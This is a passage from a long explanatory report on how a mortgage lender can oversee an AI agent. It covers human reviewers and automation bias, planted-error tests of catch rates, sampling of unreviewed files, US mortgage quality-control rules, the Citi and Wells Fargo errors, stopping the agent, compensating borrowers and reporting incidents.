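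Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the AI throughout would have earned most of them more. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Reviewers who often overrule a bank's agent may look independent, but the agent's bias can still change which groups get loans.

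After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the participants. These participants saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. Participants had only a few euros at stake and didn't have to find factual errors in documents, so the results apply more to judgement than to checking.

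Participants in an American hiring experiment followed AI recommendations much more closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports that 528 people completed 1,526 screening exercises. In each, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI strongly favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Previous experience of hiring or of AI made no detectable difference, and even people who thought the recommendations were poor could still be influenced in some circumstances.

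The format may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Wilson's candidates were equally qualified, so participants could not tell from any one résumé that a recommendation was wrong (University of Washington, 2025). They could have noticed the bias only from the pattern across several choices, and they had little time. A reviewer who has the payslip can see that $6,400 is wrong. The hiring result applies better to questions of judgement, such as whether a deposit looks suspicious. On such questions, models tested by Toles and colleagues treated people with non-English names differently.

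Review does sometimes work. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) discusses child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a computer's risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They had other information about each family, so they could tell when a score made no sense. At Alibaba, too, staff who took over after a technical failure could usually repair it. Reviewers seem to do best when they have evidence that did not come from the machine.

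### Green's argument and the replies

Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that people mostly can't do the oversight required, so the policies legitimise faulty or controversial systems without fixing them. Promising that someone will check every result gives officials and the public a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green recommends that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny before they adopt the system.

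Oversight could legitimise a bad system. At the example lender, reviewers reduce 102 faulty files to 31. Suppose their presence persuades the lender to accept a cheaper agent that puts 340 faulty files in the queue. If the reviewers still caught 70%, they would prevent far more errors than before, but 102 faulty files would get through. Borrowers would be no better off than with the better agent and no reviewers.

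An article in The Parliament Magazine replies that human oversight works in some settings and fails in others, so the EU's AI Act should require tests of it. In an earlier experiment by the same authors, people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, by Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute, starts from much the same evidence as Green. Laux accepts that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and proposes designing institutions on the assumption that they will fail.

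These replies don't refute most of Green's argument, since none of them treats a reviewer's signature as enough. They mainly disagree with Green about whether legally requiring oversight does more good than harm before anyone has tested it. Green was writing about governments, and a lender has a stronger financial reason to check that review works, at least for loans it may have to buy back. But a lender loses little when it wrongly refuses a loan.

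Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The split is a poor fit for a bank that buys its agent, because the bank sets its reviewers' caseloads and the time they get for each case. Reviewers who know about the bias still need enough time to check documents such as payslips.

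### Two Citi payments and their approvers

Banks often respond to an error by adding another approver. Two mistakes at Citi show the limits of this. Neither involved an AI agent.

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them the principal, almost $900 million of its own money. The law firm Cadwalader explains that Citibank's software sent any payment outside the bank unless staff overrode that default. Citibank's "six eyes" rule required three people to handle the transaction. JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed* describes how a maker entered the payment, a checker verified it, and a senior manager gave final approval. All three believed that changing one setting would hold back the principal, but the software required them to change three.

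Citibank discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders refused to return roughly $500 million, and in February 2021 a judge ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2022, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022).

The second mistake happened in April 2024, when Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. The Financial Times also reported that the employee had used a backup screen whose amount field was prefilled with zeros that users had to delete. Fortune (2025) reports that a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's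 account balances and caught the error an hour and a half after the bank processed the payment. Citi reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank. Citi told NBC News, in a statement carried by The Independent, that a payment of that size could not have gone out.

The third employee caught the error by looking at different evidence. The three people at Citibank all misunderstood the software in the same way, so a fourth with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. Hard limits helped in 2024, and would have helped in 2020 if the software had compared the payment with the interest due. Both errors also began with a default that staff had to override, which is a reason to fix the screen before hiring another approver.

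At the example lender, a second review of all 500 files would cost another $30,000 a month at the assumed $60 each. If the second reviewer worked independently and caught 70% of the remaining errors, 9 faulty files would pass instead of 31, and the lender would avoid about $86,000 in error costs at $4,000 per error. To break even, the second review must catch about a quarter of the errors the first one missed. If both reviewers misunderstand the overtime rule in the same way, the second won't catch that share of the overtime errors. Each reviewer may also take less care because the other is there.

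Voting among reviewers can make results worse. In the blood-cell experiment, a majority vote of seven students missed more of the rare cancerous cells than a typical student did. If each person catches an error with probability *p*, a majority of three catches it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). This is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. Maker-checker avoids this problem because one objection is enough to stop the payment.

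### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A lender can find out whether its reviewers' corrections were justified by having someone check them again, but this doesn't reveal how many errors the reviewers missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tests an AI that looks for mistakes in scientific papers, measures the two separately. It checks the AI's objections by hand, then inserts 90 known mistakes into papers to see how many the AI finds.

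The example lender could do the same by planting 20 faulty files a month in the review queue. For each one, staff outside the review team would copy a completed application, change the identifying details and insert one error, such as a payslip of $7,400 that the agent has recorded as $6,400. The file would arrive with a normal handover, and software would block any resulting letter or payment. Reviewers should know that the lender plants files, but not which ones. An error would count as caught only if the reviewer identifies it, since a reviewer might reject the file for an unrelated reason.

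The lender should also plant 20 files that contain no error. Otherwise, a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score. Reviewing all 40 files at 45 minutes each would take 30 hours a month and cost $2,400, less than one released error costs.

Suppose reviewers catch 35 of the first 50 planted errors, or 70%. With so few files, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81% (at 95% confidence), so reviewers would be missing between 19 and 45 of the 102 faulty files each month. If the catch rate were still 70% after ten months and 200 planted errors, the range would narrow to between 63% and 76%, or 25 to 37 missed files a month. Each of the four reviewers would have seen only 50 of the planted errors, so the lender should be cautious about ranking the reviewers.

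An overall catch rate can hide large differences between types of error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports its results by type and severity, each with a margin of error. One AI reviewer caught 40.7% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, but 53.3% of the numerical errors and only 8.9% of the citation errors. At the lender, reviewers might catch 90% of misread incomes and 40% of missing debts. The overall rate would be 70% if misread incomes made up 60% of real errors and missing debts the rest, but 60% if those shares were reversed. The lender should therefore plant each type of error in proportion to how often it really occurs, or weight the results to match.

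Missing information deserves special attention. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. All seven that they missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. People may miss different things, but a human reviewer could also easily miss a car loan that appears nowhere in the file. Litvak cautions that nobody knows how planted errors compare with the errors in real papers. A lender that tests its reviewers with planted errors has the same problem, because it can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of.

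Agreement rates are much easier to collect but harder to interpret. The table shows four imaginary reviewers who each review the example lender's 500 escalated files, of which 102 are faulty.

| Reviewer | Files changed | Errors caught | Agreement with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches 70% of errors, with no false alarms | 71 | 71 | 86% |
| Changes 71 files at random | 71 | 14 | 86% |
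| Catches every error, with no false alarms | 102 | 102 | 80% |

An agreement rate of 100% would be alarming because the lender knows that about a fifth of the files are wrong. A rate of 86% could result from either good or useless reviewing. The rate would also rise if the agent made fewer errors, so the lender should read it alongside the results from planted files.

Review times have a similar weakness, since an experienced underwriter may be quick because the file is simple. Lijo's model still gives a reason to investigate a sudden drop. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average and dealing with a missed one takes 10 hours, a worker who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but the organisation loses 33.5 minutes overall. The lender could compare times within one type of case and check whether the reviewer opened the payslip.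 If a reviewer approves an income figure within two minutes without opening the payslip, the lender can follow it up without any statistical analysis.

### Changing how reviewers work

Asking reviewers to form a view before they see the agent's answer has some of the best experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that this reduces over-reliance. For a disputed income, the reviewer would look at the payslip and type in the monthly figure before the software showed the agent's figure of $6,400 and the reason for the escalation. At three minutes a file, this would take 25 hours a month for all 500 cases. This method suits questions with a short answer, but a reviewer can't form a useful view of a whole mortgage application without redoing most of the agent's work.

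The timing of help matters because it may come too late once reviewers have seen the AI's answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a pair of studies on human judges of AI output, found that it was hard to help people who had already seen an answer from a system they knew was usually right.

Requiring reviewers to give a written reason for agreeing is easier to introduce, but there is less direct evidence for it. Many organisations ask for a reason only when someone overrides the machine, which makes it easier to agree. Asking for one in both cases removes that difference, and the finding that automation bias varies with accountability is some indirect support for doing so. The reason should cite evidence, such as "year-to-date total of $44,400 matches $7,400 a month", because "Agree with recommendation" doesn't show that the reviewer checked anything. The lender shouldn't let the agent draft the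 reason.

Making errors easier to find may be more effective. In Lijo's formula, halving the average time to find an error raises the catch rate from 70% to 91% with no change in review time. Reviewers would then miss 9 of the 102 faulty files, the same as if an independent second reviewer checked every case. Placing the payslip beside the recorded income might achieve this for misread figures, but probably not for missing debts. Lijo has not tested the formula on people, so the lender should confirm the prediction with planted files.

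The lender can also use planted files to train reviewers by telling them the result of each one. Epping and colleagues tested this kind of feedback with 290 people on a medical image-labelling app. In the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were cancerous. Participants also received feedback on other images, of which either 20% or 50% were cancerous. Those in the 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. The lender's planted files have the same even split, with 20 faulty and 20 clean. More false alarms would delay more borrowers whose files were correct, and the lender could measure the false alarms by counting how many clean files reviewers flag.

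The same experiment supports asking reviewers how sure they are. With the 20% feedback, averaging people's stated probabilities missed far fewer cancerous cells than counting their yes-or-no answers. Epping and colleagues averaged nine people's estimates per image, which would be too expensive for a mortgage lender. But the lender could record each reviewer's confidence and have a second person check only the low-confidence approvals. That would cost much less than reviewing every file twice.

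The evidence for rotating reviewers is weaker. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research in which people watching for a rare signal detected it less often the longer they watched. This suggests that breaks and changes of task should help, but the research did not test moving underwriters between jobs. The lender could compare the share of errors reviewers catch early and late in a shift before deciding how often to rotate them.

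Protected time means setting a minimum time for each type of review and keeping to it when the queue grows. Under the same formula, cutting reviews from 45 minutes to 29 lets 16 more of the 102 faulty files through, which would cost $64,000 a month at $4,000 each. The manager should have to count that cost before shortening reviews.

Reviewers also need the power to disagree with the agent. Without it, their reviews would do little to provide the meaningful oversight that the FCA calls for. The lender should write down the grounds for overriding the agent, as the JRC's participants wanted, and shouldn't require a manager's approval when reviewers disagree with the agent unless it also does so when they agree. It can look for signs of pressure to protect the employer by planting errors in both directions, such as overstated and understated incomes. If reviewers catch 85% of the overstated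 incomes but only 55% of the understated ones, they are protecting the lender from bad loans much better than they are protecting borrowers from wrongful refusals.

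## Finding and correcting errors in cases no one reviewed

Reviewers can correct only the files they receive. At the example lender, the agent finishes 1,500 of the assumed 2,000 monthly applications without escalating them, and 15 of those 1,500 files contain an error. The lender doesn't know which 15, and the borrowers may not know either.

### Why these errors stay hidden

A faulty file that no one reviewed has passed every test the lender applied. The figures agreed, the agent's confidence was high and the borrower didn't object. Running the same tests again would give the same result, so to find the error the lender needs evidence that neither the agent nor the escalation triggers used.

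The file also looks complete. If the agent overstated a borrower's income, the debt-to-income ratio and the loan documents are consistent with the wrong figure.

The example lender sends every proposed refusal to staff, so the errors in unreviewed files mostly involve approvals. A borrower who gets a loan has little reason to question it until the payments become difficult.

An agent that misapplies a rule repeats the mistake for every similar borrower, so 15 wrong files a month become 180 in a year. Because the mistake is repeated, the lender can search for the other cases once someone has found and understood one.

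### What a 10% sample finds

The simplest way to look for hidden errors is to draw files at random and have staff rework them from the source documents. If the lender draws 150 of the 1,500 unreviewed files each month, the sample will contain, on average, 1.5 of the 15 faulty files.

If 1% of files contain errors, a monthly sample of 150 files will include none of them about 20% of the time, even if the agent is no better than before. The usual shortcut is to raise 0.99, the chance that one file is correct, to the 150th power. This gives 22%, which is slightly too high because staff never draw the same file twice.

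Even if the lender finds no errors in a sample of 150 files, the 3/*n* rule lets it be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 2%. There could still be about 30 faulty files a month, twice the true number.

These figures hold only if the people checking the sample catch every error. If they catch 70%, as the lender's other reviewers do, they will find about one error a month on average and none in 34% of months. Finding none would then be compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%. The lender should give this work to its best reviewers, allow them more time, and plant known errors in the sample as it does in the review queue.

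Monthly results vary too much to show a trend. Even with perfect checking, the lender would find between zero and three errors in about 94% of months, so a rise from none to three could easily be chance. Over a year, it would check 1,800 files and find 18 errors on average, which would put the true rate between about 0.6% and 1.6%. But the lender can combine the months only if the agent stayed much the same throughout. If the agent's model changed in June, the lender would need to assess the two half-years separately.

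At the assumed $60 a review, the sample costs $9,000 a month, or $6,000 for each error it contains. The lender loses only $4,000 by releasing an error, so catching the errors in the sample does not justify the expense on its own. The sample is useful mainly for what it shows about the other 1,350 files. If staff trace one error to a faulty rule, they may find the other 14 errors without reviewing any more files at random.

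### 46 released errors

The lender releases 46 faulty files out of 2,000, or 2.3%. Reviewers approved 31 of them, about two-thirds, and no one reviewed the other 15. The table shows what a 10% sample of each group would contain.

| | Files a month | Released with an error | Error rate | Average number in a 10% sample | Chance of none in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | 1,500 | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5 | 20% |
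| Reviewed by a person | 500 | 31 | 6.2% | 3.1 | 3% |
| Total | 2,000 | 46 | 2.3% | 4.6 | Under 1% |

A reviewed file is about six times as likely to be wrong as an unreviewed one, because the escalation triggers send staff the difficult cases. A lender that sampled only the files the agent handled alone would miss most of its released errors. The reviewers are still useful, because without them 102 faulty files would leave the queue.

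The split of remaining errors between reviewed and unreviewed files depends on the assumed catch rate. If reviewers caught 90% of the errors in the files they reviewed, they would miss only about 10, and most of the remaining errors would be in files no one had reviewed. As reviews improve, sampling the agent's unreviewed work therefore becomes relatively more important.

### Choosing files by risk

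A lender can find more errors by sampling more heavily where it expects them. Suppose 60 of the 1,500 unreviewed files belong to borrowers who earn commission, and the agent's 15 errors are all among them. A random sample of 150 files would include about six of these borrowers. If staff instead checked all 60 and drew the other 90 files at random from the remaining 1,440, their sample would include all 15 errors.

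The combined sample has 15 errors in 150 files, or 10%, which is ten times the true rate. To correct this, staff count each commission file once and each of the other 90 files 16 times, because each of those 90 represents 16 files in its group. That gives 15 errors in 1,500 files, or 1%.

Files that merit extra checks include those affected by a new policy, those processed by a newly updated model, and loans just inside the 43% debt-to-income limit, where a small misreading can change the decision. These targeted checks work only for risks the lender already suspects, so it also needs to check some random files to find other problems. Fannie Mae's *Beyond the Guide* (2023) warns that the most common defects change as lenders fix the old ones, and treats random and targeted samples as giving different views of the risk.

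### Evidence from outside the file

Ordinary software can run some checks on all 1,500 files. It can compare the money sent with the approved loan, the recorded insurance with the insurer's list, and the lender's claim on the home with public property records. This is called reconciliation, and it works because the second record doesn't come from the agent. The third Citi employee caught the $81 trillion error similarly, by looking at account balances instead of the payment form. Income is harder to reconcile because the lender needs access to payroll or tax data, so it may be able to check only a sample of files.

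Comparing results across groups can expose a faulty rule even when each file looks plausible. Suppose the lender normally approves 90% of applicants, and 300 of this month's applicants work overtime. If the agent counts too much overtime pay and approves 96% of them, it approves 288 instead of the expected 270. Chance would typically move that number by about five, so an excess of 18 deserves investigation. In a group of 30, the same fault would add only about two approvals, which could easily be chance.

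The lender should compare groups by employer, payslip layout and type of income, as well as by nationality and other characteristics relevant to discrimination. These comparisons will produce some false alarms. If staff compare 100 groups a month and investigate every result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, they will investigate about five groups a month even when nothing is wrong.

Complaints can expose errors that customers notice, such as a missing payment or a wrong name on the contract. Before closing a justified complaint, staff should check whether the agent made the same error with other customers.

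The lender can find some of the errors that customers don't report by checking loans on which the borrower misses payments in the first few months. If 0.5% of sound loans and 5% of faulty ones default this early, about eight of the lender's 1,500 unreviewed loans would do so. About one in 11 of these would be faulty, compared with one in 100 in a random sample, so early defaults are well worth checking. But checking them would reveal fewer than one of the month's 15 errors on average, and only after the borrower was in trouble.

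### Quality control in American mortgages

American lenders were checking samples of finished files long before they had AI agents. A lender that sells loans to Fannie Mae must check samples both before closing, which the industry calls prefunding quality control, and after closing.

Fannie Mae's *D1-2-01, Lender Prefunding Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires lenders to use reviewers who had no part in originating, processing or underwriting the loan. In a full-file review, they check the data the lender entered into its underwriting software, the borrower's Social Security number, income calculations, employment, assets, the appraisal, mortgage insurance and whether the borrower will live in the home. The lender may add component reviews, which cover a single element such as income.

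Component reviews suit an agent that tends to fail at one step. At 45 minutes each, 150 full reviews take about 112 hours. In the same time, staff could check income alone in 450 files, at the 15 minutes per check assumed earlier. If all 15 errors concerned income, that larger sample would include 4.5 of them on average and almost always at least one. But income checks would miss every other kind of error, so they can't replace full reviews.

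Fannie Mae used to set a minimum prefunding sample of 10% of the previous month's loans, or 750 loans. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2026-03)* (2026) removed the fixed minimum, and lenders had to apply the new rules to all reviews from 1 July 2026. Fannie Mae can still impose a minimum on a lender whose approach doesn't identify risk well. A lender that has just introduced an agent would be unwise to check fewer loans, because prefunding reviews find errors while the lender can still correct them cheaply.

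Fannie Mae's *D1-3-01, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires lenders to select closed loans at least monthly and give each one in the random sample a full-file review. The random sample can be 10% of the lender's loans, or a statistical sample designed for 95% confidence and 2% precision over six months. Lenders must also choose other loans by risk, including early payment defaults, and can't count these towards the random sample.

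The two random options can require very different numbers of reviews. If the example lender makes 1,800 loans a month, the 10% option means 180 reviews a month. For the other option, the standard formula for the sample size is 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.02², where *p* is the expected defect rate. If the lender expects 1.64% of loans to have a serious defect, it needs about 155 reviews over six months, or 26 a month. But precision of two percentage points is too coarse for a rate below 2%, and the lender could barely tell whether its defect rate had doubled.

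Post-closing checks are also slow. A lender has 90 days from the month in which it pays out a loan to finish selecting, reviewing and reporting. If a fault began on 1 July, the lender might not finish reviewing that month's loans until the end of October. By then it could have released 60 faulty files, at 15 a month. The sample also includes only loans, so the lender has to separately sample applications that the agent wrongly closed as incomplete.

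The April announcement also removed some duplicate verification work for lenders. They no longer have to recheck income data that came automatically from an approved supplier, and they need government tax transcripts only if they used tax returns to verify income. The announcement dropped the requirement to state the root cause in written action plans. This change is harder to defend where an agent is involved, because the cause determines which other files are likely to be wrong. Lenders can still record the cause voluntarily.

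### Recent defect rates

ACES Quality Management, which sells quality control software to lenders, publishes the share of reviewed loans with a critical defect. A critical defect is the most serious grade and generally means that the lender could not sell or insure the loan. According to the company's *ACES Q2 2026 Mortgage QC Industry Trends Report shows first Q1-to-Q2 decline* (2026), the rate was 1.64% in the second quarter of 2026, below the average since the start of 2021 but above the 1.51% of a year earlier.

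Income and employment accounted for 23% of these defects, more than any other category, and just over half of the findings in that category were calculation errors. Income calculations are therefore a sensible place to concentrate checks on an agent, though errors in them were already common without one.

Defect rates also vary by loan type. Refinance loans made up 21% of the reviews but 31% of the defects, so they were about 1.7 times as likely as other loans to have a defect. ACES Quality Management's *ACES Q1 2026 Mortgage QC Industry Trends Report shows critical defect rate* (2026) describes a rise in the critical defect rate from 1.38% to 1.71% in one quarter, after a fall in interest rates led to a surge in refinance applications. A shift in the mix of borrowers could likewise change an agent's error rate, even if the agent itself stayed the same.

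Lenders chose the files behind these figures, so the rates may not represent all American mortgages. The figures also don't separate loans that AI agents processed from other loans. The example lender's 2.3% isn't comparable with these rates, because it counts errors of any severity and covers refused applications as well as loans.

A lender that waited for demands to buy back loans would learn about very few of its errors. The actuarial firm Milliman (2026) estimates that lenders will eventually buy back only 0.168% of the loans in its latest Fannie Mae group, about a tenth of the ACES defect rate. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different loans and lenders can repair some defects without buying the loan back.

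### The Wells Fargo loan modification error

In 2018, Wells Fargo disclosed that an error in an automated tool had affected mortgage customers for years. The bank used the tool, which was ordinary software and not an AI agent, to decide whether borrowers who had fallen behind qualified for a loan modification, a change of terms that would make their payments more affordable. The tool overstated the foreclosure attorneys' fees that it factored into those decisions.

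According to a 2022 order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.*, the borrowers alleged that the tool should have capped the fees at the maximum a federal programme allowed, but instead added that maximum to the fees the bank had actually incurred. If the maximum was $2,000 and the actual fees were $1,500, the tool would have counted $3,500, enough to make some people fail a test they should have passed.

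The bank found the error through an internal review, according to its August 2018 securities filing, which is reproduced in Shacknews' *Computing error in Wells Fargo mortgage tool causes loss of homes*. The bank reported that the error lasted from April 2010 until it was corrected in October 2015, and affected about 625 customers, who never paid the inflated fees. That may help explain why complaints didn't expose the error, since nobody had a wrong bill to dispute. The bank set aside $8 million for these customers, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes*.

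In November, Fortune (2018) reported that the bank had raised its count to 870 customers whom it should have offered a modification or repayment plan, and that about 545 of them had lost their homes. The period now ran from March 2010 to April 2018, when new controls took effect. That averages about nine wrong decisions a month at one of the country's largest banks, so a random sample would have contained few of them. A reviewer who reran the tool would have got the same wrong answer. To find the error, someone had to calculate the fees independently, using the programme's rules.

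Alicia Hernandez, the lead plaintiff, owned a condominium in New Jersey. The bank refused her a trial modification and foreclosed in 2015. In 2018 it wrote to tell her that it had miscalculated, and enclosed about $15,000. The court approved an $18.5 million settlement for 505 borrowers who had lost their homes. Shortly afterwards, the bank identified another 741 borrowers who met the same definition. This brought the total to 1,246, more than twice the number of foreclosures the bank had disclosed in 2018.

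Wells Fargo maintained that there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018). The bank had denied these borrowers easier terms for which they qualified, though some might have lost their homes even with those terms.

In 2016, the OCC had also found that a different calculation error in one of the bank's loan decision tools had affected 76,720 accounts and led to about 184 wrongly refused modifications. That finding gave the bank good reason to test the other inputs to its loan decisions. The bank disclosed the attorneys' fee error two years later.

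### Stopping the agent and falling back to staff

When a lender finds an error that may affect other customers, it should stop the error from spreading before it investigates fully. The example agent finishes about 70 unreviewed applications each working day. If staff know that the overtime rule caused the error, they can require prior approval for borrowers who work overtime and let the agent continue with everyone else. If they don't know the cause, they should suspend all the agent's approvals and payment requests until they do.

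Staff should make this change in the systems that control the agent's permissions, not in its instructions. They should not try to repair the agent while it is handling live cases, a mistake that added to Knight Capital's losses.

Some files will be unfinished when the agent stops. A borrower may be due to sign the next morning, or the agent may have requested a payment without receiving confirmation. The lender needs a list of these files, in order of deadline, and a person to decide what to do with each one. Otherwise, a stop that is safe for the lender could cause a borrower to lose the home.

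Staff would then need 1,125 hours a month to review all 1,500 files that normally skip review, at 45 minutes each. With the 96 hours per reviewer assumed earlier, the lender would need 12 more reviewers. If the lender knew the cause and staff had to check only the income in each file, at 15 minutes, the extra work would fall by two-thirds to 375 hours, or four more reviewers.

Stopping the agent altogether would be much harder. At an assumed five hours each, processing 2,000 applications by hand would take 10,000 hours, the work of 104 people. A lender that has moved most of its processors to other jobs can't replace the agent at that scale within a few days. It could return to an earlier version of the model if an update caused the problem, but that won't help if the agent is reading the wrong policy document. It could also switch to another supplier's model, or accept fewer new applications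 until the backlog clears.

The Paypers (2026) reports that the UK's FCA wants firms to stress-test AI systems, keep fallback options and understand how far they rely on a single model. The example lender could suspend one of the agent's permissions for a day to see whether staff can keep up.

### Finding every affected customer

Once the agent has stopped making the error, the lender has to find the cases the error affected. It should check every application where the error could have occurred, whatever the outcome. Suppose the agent began misapplying the overtime rule on 1 March, and staff discover this on 31 July. The lender has five months of applications to examine, or 10,000 files. If the fault affects 120 a month, as in the earlier example, 600 of them will be wrong. Checking only refused borrowers would miss people who got a smaller loan, paid a higher rate or gave up on their application.

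The search should include files that staff reviewed, because a reviewer may have accepted the same wrong figure. It should also extend back past the suspected start date until staff find a period with no affected files. The extra borrowers at Wells Fargo were discovered only after a court had approved the first settlement, so a lender should treat its first count as provisional.

Good logs make this search possible. For each step, the lender should keep the documents the agent used, the policy version, the model version, the data each tool returned and the resulting change to the file. Han points out that recording only the decision doesn't preserve the process behind it. Fixing the version of a model run by an outside supplier doesn't preserve everything around it either, so the same model may later give a different answer.

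The lender can find wrong incomes without reproducing the agent's reasoning, by recalculating each income from the original payslips under the correct rule and comparing the result with the recorded figure. Ordinary software can do this for all 10,000 files if it has the figures in usable form, leaving staff to check the 600 or so that differ. At 15 minutes each, that would take 150 hours. If the lender kept only the agent's summary, it would have to ask borrowers for their payslips again.

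An error of judgement, such as treating deposits from people with foreign names as suspicious, is harder to correct by recalculation. The lender may need staff to review every file in which the agent questioned a deposit, without showing them the agent's conclusion.

### Correcting and compensating

The right correction depends on what the error did. If the lender wrongly refused someone who still wants the loan, it can reopen the application, waive any new fees and honour the interest rate the borrower would have received. If it approved a loan after overstating the borrower's income, it should check whether they can afford the payments and offer help before they miss any, since it can't simply take back the loan. If it has sold the loan, it may also have to tell the buyer.

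Compensation is more difficult when the borrower has lost a home. The expert for the Wells Fargo borrowers proposed adding two amounts: the cost of renting a similar home minus the cost of staying in their own, and the home's current value minus what they would have owed under the modification. On this basis, the original 505 borrowers had lost up to $50 million, and the $18.5 million settlement covered 37% of that.

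The final, simpler formula brought each borrower's total compensation up to 38% of the unpaid loan balance at the time of the error, with a reduction for time in arrears. For an unpaid balance of $200,000, that means $76,000 before the reduction. The bank's first payments had usually been between $5,000 and $15,000. In the second settlement, the additional payments for financial losses ranged from $14,000 to $116,502, and 104 people also received money for severe emotional distress. A bank that wants to avoid such a dispute should estimate each customer's loss before deciding what to offer.

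Compensation payments can be wrong too. In a separate matter, the US Department of Justice records that Wells Fargo used a refund formula that underpaid some customers in bankruptcy, and had to pay another $658,344. Staff who didn't design a refund formula should therefore check a sample of its payments before the bank sends them all.

### Reporting failures and near misses

The lender should tell the responsible senior manager about the error as soon as it restricts the agent, and tell affected customers once it can explain what happened and what it will do. The law or its contracts may also require it to inform its supervisor and the companies that buy its loans. It shouldn't wait for a final count, which took Wells Fargo more than two years after its first disclosure.

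According to The Legal 500, the FCA said in October 2026 that it will apply its current incident-reporting rules to serious AI failures and to near misses. A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but didn't, for example because an employee stopped a payment to the wrong account. Jessica Rusu of the FCA called near-miss reporting for AI agents a regulatory priority and said it was also becoming a national security priority.

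Reports from several banks could expose faults that no single bank would notice. Suppose a supplier updates a model that ten lenders use, and each lender finds two misread payslips in its monthly sample. Each might attribute its errors to chance, but a regulator that saw all 20 could ask the supplier about the update. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they considered highly material. 81% of respondents relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms for highly material systems supplied from outside.

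Such reports would also improve the evidence on agents in banking. The Wells Fargo and Citi errors involved older software, and most measured errors by agents come from simulations. Incident reports would cover real customers and bank systems, but researchers could calculate an error rate only if firms also reported how many cases their agents handled.

Deciding which near misses are significant is difficult. The example lender's reviewers correct about 71 faulty files a month, and each is arguably a near miss. If every lender reported every such file, the FCA would receive thousands of reports about misread payslips and might overlook the important reports. The lender could promptly report errors that had a cause likely to affect many customers, got past several controls, or nearly led to a large payment, and report the rest as monthly totals by type. Regulators would also have to avoid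 punishing firms for each report, since a lender that expects a penalty has a reason to classify its near misses as routine corrections.

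## How bank jobs change when staff handle exceptions

When an agent completes the routine applications, a lender needs fewer staff, but the cases left to them are harder on average than before. Staff need enough experience to overrule the agent on these cases, and they used to gain it on the routine applications the agent now handles.

### A processor's day before and after

Before the agent was introduced, a loan processor handled each file from the first payslip to closing. At the example lender, processing an application by hand takes an assumed five hours, and each employee has 96 hours a month for files, so a processor would finish about 19 a month. In most of them, the borrower has a salary, the documents match and the hardest task is getting a missing bank statement. The processor might spend the morning on such files and the afternoon working out whether money from a borrower's uncle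 was a gift or a loan.

The agent sends four reviewers an assumed 500 cases a month, so each sees about 125, or six a working day. They usually open a file to settle one doubtful point. Proposed refusals are 10% of the lender's applications but 40% of the reviewers' cases, so reviewers spend much more of their day deciding whether to turn someone down than underwriters did. More of the borrowers they speak to are already upset.

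Some of the work is new, such as defining when overtime counts as income precisely enough for software to apply the rule. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations*, point out that formal documents seldom record the informal rules and exceptions that experienced staff use. A processor may know, for instance, that a local hospital always pays overtime a month late. Until someone turns that knowledge into a rule, the agent will keep flagging its nurses' payslips.

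Staff also rework samples of finished files, trace errors to their causes and test the corrections. Bandara and colleagues describe employees in such jobs as orchestrators of several agents, but they evaluated their approach at a small tourism business. Brookings' *Hybrid jobs* lists new roles in finance, including model risk officers who audit AI decisions. Someone who is good at processing files won't necessarily enjoy that work or be good at it.

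### Why the average case takes longer

Suppose 1,500 of the lender's 2,000 monthly applications are ordinary and the other 500 are difficult. The table uses assumed times, which average five hours per file.

| Files processed by hand | Number a month | Hours per file | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,500 | 4 | 6,000 |
| Difficult | 500 | 8 | 4,000 |
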